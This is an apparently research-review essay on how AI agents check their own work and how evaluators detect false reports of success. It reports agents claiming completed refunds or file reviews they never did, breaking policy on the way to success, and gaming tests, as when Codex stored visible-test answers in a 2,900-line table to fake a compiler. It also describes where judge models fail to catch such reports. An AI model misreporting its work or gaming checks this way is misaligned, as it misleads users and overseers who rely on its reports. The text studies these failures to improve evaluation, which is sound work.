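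The last column shows the opposite trend. When an agent is right 90% of the time, most of its error reports are false alarms, so it should check again before changing anything. An instruction such as "fix any problem your tests find" is therefore risky for an agent that usually succeeds, although it is good advice for one that usually fails.

These rates will change with the model and task. The solutions GPT-5.5 passed were right 64% of the time, which is better than average because 49% of its first solutions were right. A pass from GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds that a solution is right by only 1.8, compared with 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B.

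These measurements cover only the first round of checks, and the agents often kept working afterwards. For GPT-5.5, repairs of errors exposed in that round account for about 19 points of its 29-point gain. Most of the rest presumably came from later rounds, which caught errors that the first had missed. The 51.52% figure is therefore the reliability of an early check, and a check just before the agent stops may be more reliable.

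The definitions of "pass" and "error" are also broad. The judge models were instructed to count a check as a pass even if the agent had only listed a folder and confirmed that a file existed. This pulls down the average, because listing a folder can't reveal a wrong number inside a file. An error counted as exposed if the check's output visibly contradicted the task, whether or not the agent noticed. In some of the failed repairs, the agent may therefore have overlooked an error that its own check had exposed.

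The three judge models' annotations scored between 77% and 87% against human-reviewed labels, but this comparison covered only 20 transcripts. In 74% of runs, all three judges agreed exactly on where the first complete solution appeared, and a majority vote settled most of the others. Replay was much more reliable, producing a valid grade in 98% of attempts. I would trust the broad pattern more than the exact figures.

 

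All the runs also used the same harness and the same set of tasks. A harness that told agents to check every requirement, or gave them better tools for checking, might produce different rates. Luo and colleagues make the same point about how often agents check, but checking was nearly universal even with such sparse instructions, and they take this as a sign that the habit comes from the models.

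### Training a model on its own mistakes

One remedy for agents that check their work badly is to train them to do it better. The usual approach is to have a stronger model, the teacher, complete many tasks and then train a weaker model, the student, to imitate it. The teacher's runs include plenty of checking, but the solutions being checked contain the teacher's kinds of mistakes rather than those the student will later have to deal with in its own work.

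Luo and colleagues divided the work differently between the student and the teacher. The student worked until it had a complete solution, right or wrong. The teacher then took over on the same computer with the same history, with instructions to check the solution, repair any defects and check again. The researchers kept only the runs that the official grader passed, and deleted the teacher's instructions from them. They then trained the student on the teacher's part alone, with the student's part as context.

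With GLM-5.2 as the teacher and about 7,500 examples per student, the results on TerminalBench 2.1 were:

| Student | Before training | Imitating whole teacher runs | Imitating the teacher's checks and repairs | Gain over no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% | 9.74 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% | 16.85 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% | 11.61 points |

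The new method also did much less harm to performance on tasks the training didn't target. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the smallest student's score fell 25.87 points after it was trained to imitate whole runs, but only 2.20 points after it was trained to imitate just the checks and repairs. The two larger students improved slightly.

Only part of the gain came from better checking. On average, the students' first solutions improved by 5.50 points, and the improvement from first to final solution grew by 7.24 points. It's a little odd that the first solutions improved, since the students never trained on producing them. Perhaps training on many repairs also teaches a model to avoid the mistakes being repaired.

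This method needs a teacher that is better than the student, so it can't directly help the best model available.

### The same model with tools and a second look

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where no stronger model exists. It uses the same model to do the work and to check it, but changes the information the model has when it checks. The tasks are office jobs, such as writing legal memos, financial spreadsheets and reports, for which there is usually no test to run.

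The model first attempts each task ten times. A fresh copy then looks for disagreements between the attempts and tries to settle them from the source files. Another copy looks for errors in whatever all ten attempts agree on. A third copy reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

In the researchers' illustration, the task is to find a company's revenue. Two attempts give 100 million dollars and one gives 120 million. The copy that settles disagreements finds that the 100 million came from a draft and the final report gives 120 million. The copy that questions agreement finds that the figure is in euros, so all three attempts had the wrong currency.

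Agreement between an agent's repeated attempts at a task was weak evidence that the answer was right. On one set of tasks, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but choosing the most common answer gave the right one only 47% of the time.

The comparison also gives a fairly direct measure of rereading against testing, because some of the methods differ in little else. The scores below are averages over five sets of tasks:

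| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Model reads all ten and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| The same, with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, picking only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, picking and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Tools and files added a modest 2.1 points for Gemini and 1.0 for Claude. A more elaborate method that only reads the attempts, comparing them in pairs on one criterion at a time, did about as well as the tools (49.5 and 51.2). Telling the model what to look for added about as much again as the tools did. The full system scored 6.2 and 6.4 points higher than a single attempt.

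VeriHarness still achieved less than a third of the improvement possible from picking among the ten attempts. Always picking the best one would have scored about 63 with either model. Almost all of the gain came from tasks where the attempts disagreed. On tasks where all ten gave the same answer, the gain was 0.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues examined why the checker missed shared errors. In about 70% of cases, it had verified a correct intermediate result, while the mistake was in a later step. The checker never overturned a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it tended to look in the same places as the original attempts. When the researchers let the model write its own checking instructions from past failures, it twice wrote a rule that a recalculation matching the earlier attempts doesn't confirm them.

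The system is also expensive. Not counting the cost of the ten attempts, picking one cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and correcting it cost about three times as much.

### Where in a run a check helps

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) tried many self-checks in *Vestrum* and abandoned most of them. Their system, Vestrum, improves an existing harness by reading transcripts of failed runs, proposing changes, trying them on a few practice tasks, and keeping the ones that help. Some of the proposed changes were self-checks.

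Checks of the finished answer harmed more answers than they improved. On AMA-Bench, which asks questions about long records of agents' work, one check compared every answer with the original files. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, fixing 5 and breaking 9. Only about 30% of the answers were fully right beforehand, so those 9 were roughly a quarter of the right ones. On LoCoMo, which asks about long conversations, another check improved 2 answers and made 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that the matter couldn't be confirmed.

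The AMA-Bench check failed even though it had access to the source files. A more limited version, which checked only questions about counts and states and kept the original answer unless the files contradicted it, corrected 6 wrong answers but made 4 correct ones wrong.

The checks that Vestrum kept happen earlier, before the agent relies on what it is checking. On AMA-Bench, the agent compares each note with its source as it writes the note. On UltraHorizon, where the agent has to discover the hidden rules of a simulated world, it tests a proposed rule against every observation so far. Switching that check off lowered the score from 70.8 to 64.1 on the tasks where the researchers tried it. On LoCoMo, switching off the checks that Vestrum had kept lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2%.

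These last comparisons are the strongest evidence, since they use new tasks and the scores fell in all three repetitions. The evidence against final checks rests on much smaller counts. If a final check were equally likely to repair an answer or break one, a split at least as lopsided as the combined 7 to 15 would happen about 13% of the time. The practice runs also used weaker models, including GPT-4o-mini. On LoCoMo, a version of the whole system with two final checks scored slightly higher than the version without them, although other parts of the system may have affected that score.

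Parashar and colleagues had agents on programming tasks write tests intended to break the code they had written. They concluded in their development notes that "the author cannot grade its own adversary". The tests repeated the logic of the agent's fix, or used the code's own formula to calculate the expected answer. When a test failed, the agent sometimes blamed the test. A separate reviewer found real bugs, but fixing them didn't change the result of any hidden test.

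An early version of the UltraHorizon check rejected rules that didn't fit the observations, but the agent couldn't come up with rules that did, and the agent committed to an answer in only two of six runs. When the researchers also gave it organised tables of its observations, it committed to an answer in five of six.

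## When an agent reports success that did not happen

An agent whose checks miss a mistake usually reports that the work is done. The report is a false success if the environment state contradicts it. The shop's customer reads "I have cancelled your order and refunded $245" and closes the chat. A crash or an error message would have given someone a reason to check the payments database, but without one, nobody looks until the customer notices that the refund hasn't arrived.

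*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) classed nearly half of the failures in airline and retail customer-service tests as false successes. Judge models, the usual way to catch failures when there is no answer key, did little better than guessing at spotting these false successes. Later work broadly supports both findings, though Advani's count probably includes some cases where the agent accurately described what it had done.

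### False success and its neighbours

Several other things can go wrong with the refund, or with the agent's account of it:

| | What happened | What the agent writes | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | The refund never arrived | "Refunded $245" | The payments database |
| Honest failure | The refund never arrived | "I couldn't issue the refund, so I've passed your case to a colleague" | The payments database |
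| Lie | The refund never arrived, and the model knew | "Refunded $245" | The database, plus evidence of what the model knew |
| Overclaim | The refund arrived, but the agent never checked | "Refunded $245, and I've confirmed that it arrived" | The transcript |
| Corrupt success | The refund arrived, but the agent had authority for only $100 | "Refunded $245" | The transcript and the shop's rules |

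An honest failure leaves the customer just as short of money as a false success, but the customer knows to chase it.

An agent can report a false success without lying, because lying requires it to know that its claim is false. If the customer's bank rejects the refund an hour later, the agent has still honestly passed on the confirmation it received from the payment service. An agent that never requested the refund has less of an excuse, but it may have lost track of what it had done. Anthropic assesses lying separately and found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low.

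In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compare the agent's final response with its transcript, which avoids the question of intent. An agent overclaims if it reports work that the transcript shows it didn't do, whether or not the task succeeded. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files.

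Smyth and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training may be responsible. If graders reward reports that look complete, a model can earn the reward by doing the work or by claiming to have done it, and longer tasks increase only the effort of doing the work. They note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

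Corrupt success is the opposite problem. The outcome is right and the closing message may be entirely true, but the agent violated a requirement along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for it in τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks that a program scores mainly by the final state of a database. They had GPT-5 check each successful run against six requirements, such as following the company's policy and reporting data accurately. The share of successes that failed at least one requirement ranged from 27% when GPT-5 was the agent to 78% when Mistral-Large-3 was. They then checked all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94–95% of them.

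Only some of these violations were forbidden actions. Others included misquoted rules and invented flight details, so the share of successes that involved a forbidden action must be lower than the headline range. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, focuses more on procedure. Agents achieved every required outcome in 921 runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of them (28%), most often by acting without a necessary permission.

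### How often agents report false success

Advani's customer-service runs come from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The 9,876 runs cover eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,730 of them, the final state didn't match the benchmark's answer key.

Advani sorted these failures by searching the closing messages for word patterns. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" counted as an honest failure. Advani classed messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as ambiguous.

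The second source was AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out personal tasks in simulated apps, such as email, payments and shopping. An agent can end a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to infer from its wording whether it claims to have succeeded. Separate tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state.

| Tasks | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
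|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | – |

These percentages are shares of failed runs. Most customer-service runs succeeded, so false successes made up about one in ten of all airline and retail runs. False successes ranged from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in its false successes it tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

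The AppWorld figure depends heavily on which runs Advani counted. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani left them out. The other two had 1,042 runs that stopped without writing anything, and Advani left those out too. Counting those runs as failures would lower the false success share from 75.8% to about 49%, close to the airline and retail figures. However, when these two designs wrote "success", they were wrong about 70% of the time.

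The models tested on AppWorld were also old, with GPT-4o among the newest. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gives more recent figures for robot-manipulation tasks, where agents use camera images and sensor readings to judge whether they have finished. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the harness. These tasks differ too much from AppWorld's for a direct comparison, and each figure comes from at most 75 attempts, but recent models clearly still falsely claim success.

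### What the labels count

Labelling messages by word patterns worked fairly well for its purpose. A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. That sample left out ambiguous messages, so the true share of false successes could be higher than the table shows.

A more serious problem is that a run can be labelled a false success even when the agent did what it claimed. The patterns detect only a claim of success, and the benchmark detects only an unexpected final state. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow this, so the benchmark treats a refusal as the correct response. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy did allow a cabin upgrade, so it upgraded the customer and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure. If the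 agent had ended with "your flights have been changed", Advani's patterns would have labelled the run a false success, although the flights had changed.

Agents also break the policy and accurately report what they did. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on τ²-bench. In 19.3% of all airline runs without added safeguards, the models changed the database although the task called for no change. An agent that wrongly cancels a reservation and reports the cancellation has failed, but the customer knows what happened.

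We don't know how many of Advani's 616 customer-service false successes are like this, so the 45% and 47% are best read as the share of failures in which the agent sounded as if it had succeeded. The AppWorld labels don't have this problem, because "success" there refers to the whole task.

In the telecom tests, the simulated customer can also act and check the outcome, so a customer whose phone still has no signal can say so before the agent closes the case. If this is why false success fell to 3%, giving users a way to check the agent's work would be an effective remedy.

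But telecom also differs in other ways. Its tasks involve troubleshooting devices, and Advani's patterns, which suit refunds and bookings, would miss a claim such as "your phone is working again" and mostly class such messages as ambiguous. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be only 21%, so the patterns probably don't explain the whole gap. Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis, which seems right for a single set of tasks with 15 false successes. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

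### Why judge models missed it

Advani asked five judge models whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were, and turned the answers into a suspicion score. Advani evaluated the judges by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a judge below 0.5 tends to give genuine successes the higher suspicion scores.

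The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each worked under five conditions: with the full transcript, without the closing message, with a checklist, with none of the agent's own messages, and with instructions to go through the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message scored highest of the 25 combinations, at 0.640. When judges had the full task specification, including the expected actions, the best score was 0.632.

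Advani argues that the judges took confident wording as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, their suspicion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with confident language than for runs in which the agent admitted failure. This difference is partly reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has told the judge the outcome, but it also shows how heavily the judges relied on the agent's own account.

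Confident wording can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The judge still had to work out from the tool calls whether the agent had done what the customer wanted and followed the rules.

A judge can also mistake successful runs for failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a Mistral model as a judge on 660 τ-bench runs, and it called 99% of them failures. Its AUROC was 0.433, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps in each run. They point out that a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one.

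On AppWorld, the judges saw only the list of calls the agent had made to the apps, and the best AUROC was 0.537. Advani concludes that the judges mistook long sequences of calls for completed work, even when the calls only read data. The score is weaker evidence against judges than it looks, because every run in that test had failed and the score measured whether judges could separate false successes from honest failures. A judge that correctly and confidently answered "not completed" every time would have scored 0.5.

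### Counting words instead

Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled runs. These classifiers count the words and pairs of adjacent words in a run, give more weight to those that are rare across runs, and learn which ones point to false success. On customer-service tasks that were not in the training data, the simplest classifier reached an AUROC of 0.849. A fine-tuned language model with 184 million parameters did no better. The simple classifiers take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

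The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples from the same benchmark, while the judges had none. They came to treat "successfully" and "refund of" as signs of a false success, whereas the judges treated such language as evidence that the agent had succeeded. The definition of the labels also helped the classifiers, because a false success always contains a claim of success, while a genuine success may end with a correct refusal.

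Advani checked for this circularity by hiding the 30 most informative terms, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. So the classifier wasn't relying only on the words that defined the labels. But the check used runs of the same tasks for both training and testing, so the classifier could also have learned to recognise tasks that agents often fail.

For practical use, Advani proposes flagging the most suspicious runs for a person to review. Flagging 10% of runs found 72% of false successes, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. Advani compares this with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison is unfair to the judge. The number of false successes found must be the same whether one counts them among the flagged runs or among all runs, so:

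share flagged × share of flags that are right = share of false successes × share found

This implies that about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier were false successes (0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72), compared with about 45% of those used to test the judge (0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13). When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so it gives a fairer comparison, and the classifiers still score much higher on it.

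The classifiers' main weakness is that they learn the vocabulary of a particular setting. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to 0.83. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that wrote the simulated customer's messages, the AUROC of their own text-based monitor fell from 0.805 to 0.547.

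Agents' wording can change too. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 failures that agents had reported honestly, turning them into confident reports of success. The classifier flagged only ten of these false successes.

### Newer judges

Im's study includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more recent judge than Advani's. Two people labelled 120 of the τ²-bench runs and confirmed that in 11 of them the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. They found 55 runs entirely correct.

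| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |

GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people more often than the older judge about whether the agent had handled the task correctly (74% against 60%, weighted to represent all the runs). But giving it the airline's or shop's policy made it reject most of the good work along with the bad. Eleven cases are too few for a precise rate, but they still give reason not to trust a judge just because its verdicts are stable. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of all 2,160 runs, yet it passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark marked as failures.

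Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers, and 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one session from the wider study, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the developer's pull request hadn't changed.

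Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work behind them. When they asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These figures rose to 86.98% and 90.93% when they had it compare each claim with the records, using a list of the ways such reports go wrong. A current model can therefore judge an agent's report well if it has the records and is told what to look for.

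In that test, Yang and colleagues scored only the claims that they could confirm or refute from the records. They would exclude a claim about a refund that the customer's bank rejects an hour later, since only the payments database shows the rejection.

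## What the evaluator can see

A ten-line program that looks up a refund in the payments database can detect that the customer's bank rejected it. Even a good judge model would miss the rejection if it had access only to the agent's records, because the rejection isn't recorded there.

A session-bound evaluator reads only what the agent has put into the session: its messages, its tool calls and their results, and perhaps the files it produced. A world-querying evaluator uses its own tools to inspect the environment. Park and Choi call the two "in-band" and "out-of-band".

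The judge model that checks goals in Claude Code can see only what appears in the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to write goals whose completion the agent's own output can demonstrate, and to state how the agent should prove it, for instance by running the tests and showing that they exit without an error. The harness then records the result where the judge can read it. This works well if a command can show whether the goal has been met and the agent runs that command.

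### Why a better reader can't find a missing fact

A transcript can be identical whether a refund arrives or the bank later rejects it. An evaluator that reads only the transcript must therefore give both runs the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them, however capable the model is.

If 3 of every 100 refunds with this transcript fail at the bank, a reader can do no better than pass all 100 and be wrong about three. More generally, if a share q of the runs with a given transcript fail, a reader's error rate on those runs can't be lower than the smaller of q and 1 − q. A better model can get closer to this minimum, but it can't lower it without further evidence, such as the result of a database query.

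Real transcripts rarely match so exactly, and their differences can be informative. For instance, an expired card suggests that a refund may have failed, if the judge knows that banks often reject refunds to expired cards. A better judge can infer more from such clues, until it has used all of them.

The argument also does not apply when the work itself contains the evidence of success. An evaluator can check a mathematical proof using only the proof and the statement to be proved, and can check whether a web page contains a form using only the page. If it gets the answer wrong, a better evaluator may well get it right.

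### An experiment with a signup page

Park and Choi tested the argument by keeping the agent the same and changing only the evaluator. The agent edited a website's landing page, signup steps and marketing text to increase signups. The evaluator accepted or rejected each edit. Accepted edits went live, and rejected ones were rolled back to the last accepted version. The agent received the evaluator's reasons before its next attempt.

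A program simulated the users. It measured four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button or link, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up, and the length of the text. A formula turned these into a probability of signing up, which the program applied to a fixed group of simulated people. It reused the same random numbers in each cycle so that an improvement couldn't show up as a decline by chance.

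The agent and the simulator ran in separate containers, on networks with no route between them. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string from the simulator's side. They also searched the agent's output for that string in every cycle and never found it.

They compared three evaluators:

- The first accepted the agent's own claim that its change was an improvement.
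- The second was a judge model stronger than the agent. It read the full text of the files, the exact changes, the agent's summary and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to watch for decorative additions that make a page heavier.
- The third accepted a change only if the simulator's signups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. The counts below follow from the rates Park and Choi report, and the signup figures are averages over three runs that started at about 33 signups.

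| Evaluator | Changes accepted (of 18) | Accepted changes that lowered signups | Real improvements rejected (of 8) | Highest signups reached | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge model | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 (38%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 8 | 0 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

One of the runs that relied on the agent's claims shows how this happens. The agent first removed two signup steps, which raised signups from 33 to 47. A clearer landing page raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added a line about how many people used the product, an email field and a customer's testimonial. These additions are standard marketing advice, and the agent expected each to help, but signups fell to 91. The agent's early claims were right because the plausible changes were also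 effective. Once it had made the obvious improvements, plausibility was no longer a good guide to whether a change would work.

The judge wrongly accepted a new header with a list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It also wrongly rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups, on suspicion that they had broken some links.

The experiment had too few cycles to show whether the judge was better than chance. An evaluator that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would accept at least five of the eight real improvements about 32% of the time.

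The judge could, in principle, work out all four features from the files, but it did not have the formula connecting them to signups. Nobody has such a formula for real people, which is why companies test changes on some of their users before adopting them.

### The control task and the accept-or-reject variant

Park and Choi also ran a task on which their argument predicts that the judge will do well. The page had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. All the evaluators had this list of requirements.

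The judge now accepted every change that met a further requirement and rejected every one that didn't. The evaluator that trusted the agent's claims did almost as badly as before, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing, so the claims alone were uninformative on both tasks. These results show that a judge that sees only the session can be very accurate when the session contains what it needs.

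The two tasks are not perfectly comparable, because the useless changes on the signup task did damage, while those on this task were harmless, such as rewording text that already met the requirements. Even so, the comparison makes it unlikely that the judge was simply bad at reading web pages.

Another variant tested whether the agent had done better because the measuring evaluator told it how many signups each change gained or lost. Park and Choi repeated the signup task but told the agent only whether its change had been accepted. The runs ended with 110.0 signups on average, compared with 113.0 when the agent received the numbers. Most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping bad changes off the site, although three runs are too few to rule out a modest effect of the numbers.

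### How much the signup experiment can bear

Park and Choi describe their paper as a preliminary draft. They used one agent model, one judge model and three runs per evaluator on each task. They also changed their main definition after registering it. The registered version counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, so all three evaluators would have scored 0%, because every bad change they accepted did harm. The new definition counts harmful changes, which is more sensible, and they disclose the switch.

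A more basic problem is that the third evaluator accepted changes by the same measure the researchers used to score the results, so it couldn't accept a harmful change and its signups couldn't fall, whatever the agent did. This guaranteed its perfect record, so the informative results are the other evaluators' mistakes and the control task.

The researchers also chose the simulator's formula, and the judge would have looked better if they had made testimonials raise signups. They defend their choice by citing research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible had no effect or did harm. That research supports the general pattern but not any particular error rate. Real signups are also delayed and noisy, so an evaluator that accepts every measured rise would sometimes accept one that was due to chance.

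An evaluator that measures real outcomes can still measure the wrong thing. The third improvement that the judge wrongly rejected removed a verification step and raised signups by seven. The judge objected that the change would only bring in unverified signups. The rejection was an error by the simulator's count, but many website owners would agree with the judge.

### When reading the code is enough

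In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a session-bound judge can work very well. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and made cheating easy. An agent could open the file of test cases, copy the expected answers into its program, or edit the script that ran the tests. The researchers also hid up to ten test cases per problem.

A judge model then read each problem and the agent's final program, and decided whether the agent had cheated. On problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5, as the judge, missed no known case of cheating and raised one false alarm. The hidden tests added little. Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, but four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and hidden test without solving the problem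 in general.

The judge's record is based on very few cases of cheating. The 308 submissions used to test the judges included only 12 instances, and on the unambiguous problems just four submissions contained copied answers. People mainly reviewed submissions that some method had flagged, so the count could leave out cheating that every method missed.

Even so, the result is unsurprising. A program that prints stored answers contains those answers, so the evidence was in the code the judge was given. Contest programs are also short, which leaves little code to search.

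### Hidden tests on large programs

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied much larger programs in *SpecBench*. Agents built 30 systems, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Each agent had a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the features in ways that the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test would check both in one query.

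Zhao and colleagues compared agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size is only a rough guide to the gap (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

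In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

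Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursues the score at the expense of the goal. That label is too broad, because their analysis found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

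Honest mistakes could also produce a large gap between visible and hidden test results. If each feature works 90% of the time when combined with others, and a hidden test needs four features at once, the test passes about 66% of the time (0.9⁴, assuming independent failures). The gap is still a good measure of how far passing the visible tests can mislead, whatever the agent's motives.

### How these findings fit together

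*EvilGenie* and the signup experiment are consistent with each other because stored answers are visible in the code, while the reactions of a site's users aren't in its files. Park and Choi make the same point, and their control task supports it.

*SpecBench* falls in between. The database's fault was in its code, so a sufficiently good reader could have found it by tracing how separate parts of a large program interact, but a single hidden query was enough to expose it. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder for judges to detect in larger programs, and they cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on real software than on contest problems. There is therefore a strong practical case for running large programs, even when reading the code could in principle reveal the fault.

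*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much access helps an evaluator. It used 516 records of agents searching for information, changing files and databases, and operating office software. Each model judged them with and without tools to search the web or inspect the environment. Access raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score, which penalises both missing real successes and counting failures as successes, from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without access, so a stronger model can beat a weaker one that has tools.

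Inspecting only the final state can also miss harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a judge that read transcripts with one that inspected the environment. Of 127 harmful agent runs, both judges caught 66, the environment judge alone caught 33, the transcript judge alone caught 10, and both missed 18. In one of the runs that both missed, an agent had deleted some files, and the environment judge couldn't tell them from files that had never existed.

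A judge investigated less when it had an account of what had happened as well as access to the environment. On 150 computer-use runs, it made 12.6 tool calls on average, compared with 24.1 for a judge that had only the environment. Setia and colleagues recommend using two separate judges instead and flagging a run if either finds harm, although this raised the number of false alarms on 86 harmless runs from 6 to 15.

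### Checking the environment in practice

The simplest check is to read a record back after writing it. In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent had to silence notifications on an Ubuntu computer and claimed to have clicked the right switch. Its screenshots were inconclusive, so a second agent looked at the live desktop and still saw a notification. It then read the system settings and confirmed that the switch was off.

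It helps to read the stored value instead of looking at the screen, because two words typed into one spreadsheet cell can look almost the same in a screenshot as two words in neighbouring cells. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a program that reads the application's state with a judge model on 120 tasks. The program's verdicts matched human verdicts on 113 tasks, while the judge model's matched them on 95.

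An agent can read back its own changes, which will expose a write that failed. Reading back won't expose a misread amount unless the expected value comes from the original order. If a separate agent does the reading, it should not change the work. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge that lacks evidence sends a probe to inspect the live environment, with instructions not to finish or repair the task.

A good check also looks for changes that nobody asked for. Banerjee, in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that refunds the right invoice but also alters another customer's record. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a way to catch this in simulated environments. A program compares the database before and after the run, row by row, and a judge model decides whether the intended change was made and nothing else was changed.

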